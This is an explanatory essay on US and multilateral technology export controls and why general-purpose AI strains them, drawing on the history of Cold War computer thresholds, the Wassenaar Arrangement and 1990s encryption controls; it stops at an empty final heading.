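# Can narrow technology controls stay narrow when AI is general-purpose?

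## How technology controls are drawn, and why general-purpose AI strains them

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Weapons are obvious candidates for control, but the decision is harder for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. For example, a processor that runs weather forecasts can also run missile simulations.

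Three US departments share the work of controlling technology (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of commercial items with military potential. Commerce does this through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and sets out its rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

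American officials have promised more than once to keep these controls narrow, which means restricting only listed items, sectors, end uses or users. In 2010 the Obama administration reviewed the system and found that it "tries to protect too much", with almost 130,000 licences issued in the previous year. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control Reform Initiative* (dated to 20 April by FAS's *Export Control Policy as a Guide to Secrecy Reform*) gives the goal as "to build high walls around a smaller yard".

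The better-known wording is "small yard, high fence", which means strictly enforced controls on a few technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, appears to have been the first official to adopt it as policy, on 12 October 2022, the week after the administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, noted that think tanks and universities had discussed the idea for years, and added, "We are now implementing it." Ordinary trade with China was to continue. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that the strategy was falling short because it aimed to transform technology competition without upsetting the world economy. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that the controls have since grown to cover large parts of the chip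 and computing industry.

General-purpose AI makes it particularly hard to keep the promise that technology controls will stay narrow. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks in many sectors without being built for any one of them, and the chips used to train it are just as general-purpose. Most of the laws available to control the technology were written before it existed.

### One shipment through the US system

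An American company might sell a server full of AI chips to a hospital group in Malaysia that wants it for reading X-rays. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, a guide to the order of steps exporters should follow, starts from five facts about such a sale: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* sets out the jurisdiction of the EAR, which cover everything inside the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is. The server therefore stays under the regulations after it reaches Malaysia, and a later resale can need its own licence. An item subject to the EAR needs a licence only if the answers to the five questions require one.

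To classify the server and its chips, the company looks for them on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Entries usually set technical thresholds, so an entry may cover a fast machine but not a slower one of the same type. For AI chips the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. A chip that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 8,000, and so does one that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations. The company may classify its own product or ask BIS to do so, but it is responsible for any mistake. An item that fits no entry is classified as EAR99.

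Each entry on the control list gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter checks those reasons against the Country Chart, a grid of destinations. A cross in the relevant cell means that the exporter needs a licence, unless a licence exception applies. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear diversion from there to other buyers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the starting date as 19 November 2026. A hospital group headquartered in the United States could avoid the requirement if the exporter filed the necessary reports, but a Malaysian group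 could not.

**Who will receive it, and for what?** Even if the chips had been too weak for the list, the company would still have to check the buyer against the denial orders of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. It would also have to consider end-use controls, which require a licence because of what an item will be used for, even if the item is on no list. The traditional triggers are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. *Control Policy* (BIS, 2024) includes a more general trigger, for microprocessors and their software going to military end uses or end users. The fifth question, about what else the buyer does, covers people who finance or forward goods for a weapons project.

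For a given country, a list entry controls a few items for every use, including X-rays, while an end-use control applies to only a few uses but covers nearly every item, including unlisted EAR99 goods. Licence exceptions, which relax the list-based controls, generally do not apply to end-use and end-user controls.

BIS can also require a single exporter to get a licence for specified transactions by sending it an is-informed letter, without first amending the regulations for everybody. The requirement takes effect immediately, even for goods already in transit (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). For foreign-made items, officials may give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. An exporter who has received no letter cannot assume that no licence is needed.

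### Controls beyond the border, and inside it

If the hospital group instead buys its chips from a factory in Asia, and the chips never enter the United States, American law may still apply in either of two ways.

The older approach is to count American content. A foreign product falls under the EAR if controlled US parts or software make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a small group of the most restricted countries. For some sensitive products BIS sets no minimum share, so any amount brings the product under the EAR.

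The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. BIS checks whether the item is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or whether it was made in a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. A chip may fall under the EAR, for example, because of the machine that etched or tested it. The rule has several versions, each of which pairs a description of the product with a second condition, usually the destination country or the involvement of a particular organisation on the Entity List.

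Controls also apply inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The rule covers source code, which engineers write, but not object code, which machines run. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15*, technology can be released by letting someone inspect it or by discussing it with them. An engineer in California who explains a controlled chip design to a foreign colleague may therefore have exported it. The export is treated as going to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule does not apply to naturalised Americans or permanent residents of the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed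 exports*.

### What the regulations leave free

Two exclusions keep most science outside these controls. The first covers published material. The EAR no longer applies to unclassified technology or software once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Submitting a manuscript to a journal for publication also qualifies. BIS still controls some encryption software, as well as computer files that a machine can use to make a gun, even after they are published.

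The second is the fundamental research exclusion, which covers technology and software that arise from research intended for open publication. BIS defines such research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. A sponsor may review the paper before publication to protect a patent or remove its own secrets. The exclusion stops covering a result once the laboratory decides to keep it to itself.

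The exclusion also covers only the results of research, not its inputs. In guidance on biological research, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes a company that gives a university proprietary technology for a joint project, on condition that the university does not publish the technology. Showing it to a foreign researcher on the project may require a deemed export licence, even if the project's own results will be published.

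### Where general-purpose AI breaks the fit

An entry on a control list works when its description of an item also captures what makes the item dangerous. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has examined how the multilateral standards that many countries share apply to AI. Under these standards, software that a list doesn't name is controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. Technology is controlled if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A model trained on labelled radar images to steer a particular missile meets these tests fairly easily. A general language model that an arms maker uses to write the missile's software fits them much less easily, because nobody designed it for missiles and a rival model might have done the job as well. SIPRI concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms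 would mostly fail the "required" test even where the finished model would pass it.

The lists still work for some models. SIPRI points out that many arms producers collect and label their own training data, which leaves evidence of what a model is for. Off-the-shelf models are harder to control, and widening the definitions would not solve this because, by SIPRI's account, states could not control every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Sector labels have the same problem. "Medical" describes how the Malaysian hospital plans to use its server, which is the same machine that a weapons laboratory would buy.

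End-use controls apply to the buyer's plan, but they depend on what the seller knows, and neither seller nor buyer can know very much about how a general-purpose machine will be used. The hospital group may truthfully say in March that it is buying for X-rays, then rent out its spare capacity in September. BIS tried to address that problem in the November 2026 rule. The owner or operator of a data centre abroad needs a licence if, after the original sale, the data centre begins to supply significant volumes of compute to companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

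BIS calls this an end-use control, though purpose plays only a small part in it. Exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers and where the parent company is based, but they generally do not have to find out what the customer computes. Officials seem to rely on the customer's identity and ownership when they cannot observe the use.

Restricting particular users is also hard. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to companies in which listed organisations hold 50 per cent or more, to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries. It suspended the rule within weeks. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

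A further difficulty, which diligence cannot remove, is that a model's capabilities arrive together. In explaining why adversaries should not train advanced models, BIS said that such models could support weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. The skill that lets a model repair a hospital's booking software also helps it break into other people's software. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, but a licensing officer who approves the transfer of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which with its architecture make a working copy) approves the transfer of all its capabilities.

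Remote access also strains these controls, because an export, in the ordinary legal sense, is a shipment or transmission out of the country. When a Chinese company rents time on a server in Malaysia, it sends in data and gets back results, but the chips stay where they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the growth of cloud computing as the reason for treating remote access more like physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since September 2026.) Developers also sell access to models that run on their own machines, and whether that counts as an export is disputed. Even when a copy of a model does cross a border, no customs officer sees it. SIPRI expects enforcement to depend on specialised audits and digital forensics.

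As the publication rule is worded, a model falls outside the EAR if its developer posts the weights for anyone to download, while an equally capable model that the developer keeps private remains subject to the regulations. This is one reason controls on AI software have stayed limited. Cremean found in 2025 that existing controls covered only niche models with unpublished weights, and judged that many broader controls would not work.

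### Drawing the line by quantity

Even a general-purpose technology can have a boundary. A regulator could base it on how much computing power a customer gets instead of what the customer uses AI for. Training an advanced model takes far more compute than reading a hospital's X-rays, so a limit on compute would leave the hospital and almost every other customer alone, without anyone having to decide what counts as medicine. Sellers can also measure compute before delivery, unlike a customer's intentions. Officials could similarly limit capability by testing finished models and controlling those that score above a threshold, whatever their advertised purpose.

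The November 2026 rule partly achieves the first of these. BIS applies its remote-access control only to "significant" volumes of compute, so small customers fall outside it, whatever their sector. BIS says it is targeting the level of computing power that can train or run advanced models.

Yet BIS did not rely on quantity alone. It exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because these "do not pose the same national security threat". Such systems can use enormous amounts of compute, so a limit based only on quantity would have covered them. Officials therefore had to define the exemption by use, and somebody now has to check that customers who claim it are running recommender systems. A compute threshold also becomes less meaningful as developers learn to do more with less compute, and a determined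 buyer can avoid it by dividing a large order among several suppliers. A capability test would track the danger more closely, but only as well as it predicts what people will do with the model.

These objections weaken the case for thresholds but do not defeat it. A threshold set high enough can affect few customers while covering every purpose they might have. Whether that counts as a small yard depends on whether one measures it by customers or by purposes. A control can also widen in some respects while narrowing in others, because its scope depends on items, activities, uses, users and countries. In a single document in November 2026, BIS added remote access and five countries to its chip controls and formally withdrew a worldwide licence requirement that it had never enforced.

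Three questions about any technology control need separate answers. The first is whether officials drew the boundary by item, technical threshold, use, user or country. The second is which way the boundary later moved, and on which of those dimensions. The third is whether it moved because of the technology itself, evasion, commercial pressure, a court, or a bargain with another government.

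## Computers on the Cold War control lists, 1949 to the 2000s

Western governments were trying to control computers, a general-purpose technology, decades before AI chips existed. During the Cold War they coordinated their embargoes on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members, including the United States, Britain and France. Eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953. CoCom was informal, with no treaty behind it and no power of enforcement, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress.

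CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which held dual-use goods such as jet engines and computers. The most contentious of these goods were under embargo, so a member could sell them only if all the others agreed to an exception. Members could sell some less sensitive goods in fixed quantities, and others freely as long as they watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

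The members reviewed the lists every few years. Governments proposed additions and deletions, others made counterproposals, and decisions had to be unanimous. In Washington, technical specialists prepared the American position. They considered an item's civilian and military uses, whether Communist or neutral countries already made it, and whether a buyer could work out how to copy it.

### How the lists grew and shrank

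CoCom never published its lists. Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the length of the embargo list from published national lists and private interviews, and the Office of Technology Assessment reproduced their figures. By their estimate, the list had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members cut it from 265 to 170 in 1954, the year after the armistice, and from 181 to 118 in 1958, which was still more than in 1949. It grew again to 161 in 1965 and stood at 149 in 1976.

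Controls on China also widened during the Korean War. The CIA's *List of Export Control Lists (U.S., U.K. and International)*, compiled at the time, records a China embargo that covered nearly everything on CoCom's industrial lists, plus 35 other categories. The allies dropped the stricter treatment of China in 1957.

These changes had more to do with politics than with technology. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the cuts to better relations with Moscow and to European governments that wanted more trade. The United States was also losing the leverage its aid provided. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

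The number of entries is a crude measure of scope, because one entry can cover a single machine or a whole industry. CoCom could also relax a control without changing the list, by granting exceptions, and it allowed more and more computers to be exported to communist countries this way while they remained under embargo. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers made up more than half of the value in each of the last four years of that period. In 1977 CoCom rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, although its own exporters had made 419 of the 1,087 requests.

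### Know-how instead of products

In February 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel proposed shifting the focus of export controls mainly to design and manufacturing know-how. The panel, chaired by J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, had studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is better known as the Bucy report.

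The panel reasoned that customers who buy a finished product rarely learn how to make it, because taking it apart seldom reveals current manufacturing methods. A supplier who builds a factory and trains the staff, however, can pass on nearly everything. The panel ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by effectiveness, from complete "turnkey" factories down to trade exhibits. It wanted tight control over the most effective methods and over "keystone" equipment, such as the one unusual machine that completes a production line. Most ordinary product sales could then go ahead quickly, unless the product had direct military significance.

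The panel also advised officials to judge a product by what it could do, whatever the buyer said it was for. For know-how, it advised them not to rely on promises about end use at all, because "the release of know-how is an irreversible decision".

The proposal would have narrowed controls on products while widening them on activities. The panel wanted closer control of Americans who worked as consultants in Communist countries, and of those countries' citizens who trained in American laboratories. The panel's argument applies better to jet engines than to computers, because someone who buys a computer can use it to design many other things without knowing how to build a computer.

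Controls tightened during the 1980s and in some respects widened. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate sales to other countries, including non-Communist ones that CoCom did not cover. The United States also tried to restrict oil and gas equipment, despite strenuous opposition from its allies. In January 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported a National Academy of Sciences committee's warning that such actions had made foreign customers see the United States as an unreliable supplier. The committee also cited Defense Department estimates that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could obtain the technology that controls denied it.

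Richard Perle, a former assistant secretary of defense, defended the tightening and complained that "six years of hard work are threatened by commercial greed" (Multinational Monitor, 1987).

After the Berlin Wall fell, President George H. W. Bush proposed removing many of the industrial controls, and the allies agreed, according to the Wikipedia article *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. In 1990 and 1991 they replaced the industrial list with a shorter "core list". CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members could not agree on which countries to control, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's 2006 report to Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

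### A speed limit for computers

Officials needed a way to distinguish supercomputers from office machines. For more than a decade they used a formula called composite theoretical performance, which gave each computer a score in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula accounted for the length of the numbers each processor handled and combined the scores of all the processors in the machine. The score was theoretical because it described the hardware's maximum speed, and a real program might run far more slowly.

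In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer that scored above 195 MTOPS. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Western Europe, Japan and other close partners could buy computers without a licence, while Iran, Iraq, North Korea and a few others could buy almost none. Two groups fell in between, and most of the controversy was about the riskier one, Tier 3. It had about 50 members, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table shows the score above which a sale to a Tier 3 country needed an individual licence. Exporters could often ship somewhat weaker machines under a licence exception if they kept records and filed reports.

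| Date announced | Licence needed above | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS (before the country tiers) | Faster computers and more uses for them |
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | A Stanford study judged the machines uncontrollable |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Officials judged weaker machines too widely available to control |
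| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Continuing advances in the industry |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | "Widespread commercial availability" |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton favoured ending the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Officials expected powerful new servers on the market |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | A new formula, and fast clusters in China |

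The separate limits for military and civilian buyers were hard to enforce. A Russian nuclear weapons centre reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and a Chinese military institute allegedly acquired a Sun Microsystems machine through a distributor in Hong Kong. China did not let American officials check on delivered computers until 1998. In 2000 the administration merged the two limits and called 28,000 MTOPS "a realistic and enforceable control level" in the Federal Register (2000).

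Ordinary machines kept reaching the limits because the formula measured speed, and every computer was getting faster. By 2004 a new desktop typically scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, roughly 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit. One Intel Itanium processor scored 6,500, and officials based the 2002 figure on a server with 32 of them, which scored about 190,000. Officials also had to find and update every number in the regulations. One figure of 500 MTOPS stayed in a section on licence processing after they had raised the main limits several times, because they had "repeatedly overlooked" it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

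Buyers could also get around the controls by linking many uncontrolled computers into a cluster and spreading a calculation across them. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by congressional auditors at GAO, described clusters built from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licence limit at the time. It concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. One Indian computing centre on the Entity List was already advertising its own cluster design.

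A cluster was not necessarily a good substitute for a supercomputer, however. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to run than to build. The Defense Department found in an October 2001 analysis that clusters did not match the capabilities of a single high-performance machine. The controls may therefore have made supercomputing slower and more laborious for countries such as India and China without preventing it.

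### Thresholds set by what was on sale

Each time the White House raised the limit, it argued mainly that computers below the new level were, or soon would be, so easy to buy that controlling them was pointless. Under a law of November 1997, Congress required the president to justify each new limit for Tier 3 more fully, by reporting on foreign supply, all the military uses of the newly decontrolled computers, and how those uses would affect national security.

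GAO repeatedly found that the reports fell short. It had already criticised the 1996 change in *Export Controls* (1998), which found that the Stanford study behind the decision lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern might use them.

The 2002 increase had even weaker support. It began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The president's report named ten companies that would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002, but when GAO auditors contacted them that spring, only Unisys was making one. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) also reports that seven revisions since 1993 had by then raised the limit almost a thousandfold.

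The State Department accepted some of the criticism but argued, reasonably, that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively. If that was right, strict limits would mainly have reduced American companies' sales. Yet a limit based on what is on the market reflects only what the government thinks it can stop, not how dangerous the machines just below the limit are. The auditors' survey also suggests that officials sometimes overestimated what was on the market.

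By 2001 few experts defended MTOPS as a measure. The Defense Science Board, GAO and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, all recommended abandoning it. CSIS also wanted to abolish the controls on computer hardware, because it thought no single number could describe the performance of a networked system. President Clinton favoured ending the controls too, but the 1997 law prevented this, and in 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions.

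Officials replaced the formula instead. Cheap processors had gained instructions for handling sound and video, which use short numbers, and counting these could exaggerate a machine's scientific power by as much as a factor of two. The new formula, adjusted peak performance, counted only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. It multiplied the speed of vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were common in specialised supercomputers, by 0.9, and the speed of other processors by 0.3. The new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops therefore allowed an ordinary machine 2.5 trillion calculations a second but a vector machine only about 0.83 trillion. (The measure now used for AI chips, total processing performance, counts short operations again.)

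The better formula did not resolve the argument about where to set the limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75. Of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical and that computers lasted only three to six years. GAO answered that a computer too old for the Pentagon could still be useful to another country's military.

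It is hard to say how much the control narrowed over these years. The limit rose enormously, until computers rated at thousands of MTOPS could be exported freely. But the fastest machines were improving too, and officials still aimed to control the most advanced ones. They had to keep raising the limit just to keep ordinary desktops outside the control.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's members and several former adversaries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996. It maintains common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but its members decide for themselves which exports to license. A government could block another member's sale under CoCom, but a Wassenaar member that refuses a sale can't stop another member from selling the same thing to the same customer.

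Members change the lists by consensus, and the lists are politically rather than legally binding, according to SIPRI. Governments have sometimes changed their own controls before the group agreed. The United States raised its computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, and State Department officials warned that acting first could make future agreements harder. The other members accepted the same figure that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

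Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made consensus much harder to reach, since both countries are members. Removing Russia would be difficult because Russia would have to agree. According to an analysis reported in WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, Russia uses its membership partly to veto proposals that might harm its interests.

When members cannot update a control list, it misses new technologies and starts to restrict ordinary products as they improve past its old limits, as desktop computers did in the 1990s. Some members have therefore begun adopting similar controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one". In early September 2024 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan expanded their national controls within three days of each other, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. The American measures covered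 quantum computing, chipmaking equipment and additive manufacturing. Norway introduced new controls in October.

The deadlock is only partial. In September 2026 the European Commission added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the EU's list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the update reflected decisions that Wassenaar and two other export control groups took in 2025, and further commitments that EU countries had accepted within Wassenaar.

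## Encryption software: a control that was cut back

In the 1990s, while American officials kept raising the speed limit for exported computers, they were trying to restrict encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States had restricted encryption exports since the early Cold War, but it gave up most of the restrictions between 1996 and 2000.

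### Why encryption counted as a weapon

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of serious encryption equipment were governments and armed forces. The State Department therefore classed all cryptography as munitions, whatever its purpose, and took advice on it from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Diffie and Landau (2005) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that every export needed its own licence naming the final customer, whom a company selling through resellers often could not identify. Officials could refuse a sale even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. Diffie had helped to invent modern cryptography, and both he and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules.

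Civilian cryptography grew quickly in the 1970s. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed, for its unclassified but sensitive data. Academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA tried to restrain the research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that an NSA employee told an engineers' society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The talk went ahead after the university's lawyers reviewed the matter.

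Export controls worked better on products than on research. They also weakened encryption inside the United States, because American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and few wanted to build a separate, stronger version of their products for Americans.

As commerce moved online, the munitions label became hard to defend. Computers need cryptography to verify each other's identity because they can't recognise a voice, as people do on the telephone. Officials tried to separate military from civilian systems by the strength of their encryption. That failed because, as Diffie and Landau point out, a bank moving a billion dollars needs the same protection as a general sending a top-secret message.

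### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used approved algorithms could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key, the length DES uses, has 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion. If the algorithm has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works, so the 16 extra bits make the search 2^16, or 65,536, times longer. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years for a 56-bit key.

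Encryption that protected data for only a month was too weak for a company's product plans or staff records. But even 40-bit encryption, if widely used, could have hindered the NSA's surveillance, because interception equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second.

The government also tried to get access to stronger encryption. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, an 80-bit system in which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys, but few adopted it.

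### PGP and the Bernstein case

The American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. In June 1991 it appeared on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, and spread around the world. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. Charles Arthur reported in *The Independent* that exporting such software without a licence carried a maximum prison term of 51 months.

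The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996, in a letter that Zimmermann's lawyer made public (Dubois, 1996). They gave no reason, and one of them stressed that the law had not changed, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. Diffie and Landau suspect that the decision was influenced by a book of PGP's source code, which MIT Press had printed in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government had not challenged the press's right to print it.

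Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, instead sued the government in February 1995. He had written a short encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he did, both for the program and, at first, for the academic paper describing it. A district judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment.

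The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can operate a computer, but the majority answered that people also write source code for others to read, and that a practical function does not cancel the protection of speech. Because the majority treated the code as speech, it found the licensing system far too open-ended. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline once a case reached the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

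Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want to use encryption code, not read it. The majority had also kept its ruling narrow, declining to hold that all software is speech and expressing no view on object code, the form that a computer runs.

The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the government loosened the regulations before the rehearing. The appeals court sent the case back in 2000, and Bernstein lost in 2003 for lack of standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The 1999 opinion therefore binds no court, including those hearing speech arguments in the 2026 litigation over AI models.

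### From munitions to 56 bits

In late 1996 President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Encryption now counted as dual-use, nominally a large concession, but the State Department staff who handled it moved too, and the new rules denied encryption software the exclusions that other software had, including those for published material and fundamental research. Posting code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export. Exporting source code on a floppy disk required a licence, though exporting the same code in a printed book still did not.

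The Commerce Department also let companies export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if they committed to "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key (Federal Register, 1996). In the summer of 1996, an expert panel set up at Congress's request had recommended making DES products easy to export. Thirteen of its sixteen members held security clearances, so officials could hardly dismiss the panel as unaware of the security risks.

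By then 56-bit keys were also becoming too short to be secure. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, entered a public contest to break a DES message. Its machine had more than 1,800 custom chips, each with 24 units that searched separate ranges of keys for one that made the message readable. EFF announced that it had found the key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers working together, was 39 days.

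The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, according to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*. It was somewhat lucky to find the right key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. Trying all of them at that speed would have taken a little over nine days. The table applies the same speed to other key lengths.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Export treatment |
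|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | Quick approval from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days | Conditional from the end of 1996, general from the end of 1998 |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years | The Wassenaar limit for mass-market products, agreed in 1998 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^20 years | Selected sectors in 1998, most private buyers in 2000 |

In September 1998, two months after the contest, the administration announced it would allow the export of 56-bit products without requiring key recovery. By then customers wanted 128 bits. Strong encryption cost no more to build or run than weak encryption, so even people with modest secrets saw no reason to accept less.

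### Exceptions for banks, hospitals and shops

For stronger products, officials tried setting export rules by sector. *Encryption Items* (1998), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), allowed exports of encryption products with keys of any length to banks and financial institutions in specified countries. The White House (1998) announced similar treatment for insurers, health and medical organisations, online merchants and foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The health exception excluded biochemical and pharmaceutical firms.

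Browser makers could not ship strong encryption only to people who would use it for banking, because the same browser went to everyone. Exported browsers instead used weak encryption by default and switched to 128-bit encryption when a website presented a special certificate, which at first only financial organisations could get. The same browser could therefore protect a bank transfer more strongly than a private letter.

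Meanwhile, Congress was considering bills to loosen the controls. In 1999 one of them had passed five committees and was on its way to the House floor when Vice President Al Gore, then running for president, announced that the administration would change the regulations itself. Diffie and Landau note that this gave industry much of what it wanted while leaving the executive branch free to change the rules again.

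The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000. It allowed exports of encryption with keys of any length to companies, individuals and other non-government users almost everywhere, usually after a technical review. This general permission replaced the exceptions for banks, health organisations and online merchants. Widely available products, which the rule called "retail", could also go to governments. Exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained banned.

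The boundary now depended much less on the strength of the product and more on the buyer. Products outside the retail category still needed a licence if the buyer was a government, and officials excluded equipment for protecting large communications networks from that category. Those networks were the main targets of American interception, so the NSA kept some of the control that mattered most to it.

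The European Union then went further in June 2000, ending its controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners. The United States announced matching changes in July. European governments had been alarmed by reports that an American-led interception network, Echelon, was spying on commercial communications.

Diffie and Landau see the internet as the main reason the controls were cut back, because it created a huge demand for encryption and made software hard to contain. Open-source programmers were scattered around the world, so officials had no single manufacturer to regulate. The armed forces also wanted to buy cheaper commercial products with good security, which companies had little reason to make if they could not export them. The Bernstein case added the risk that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code. After the attacks of September 2001,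 Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but he found no support in Congress or the Bush administration and soon dropped the idea.

### What remains of the controls

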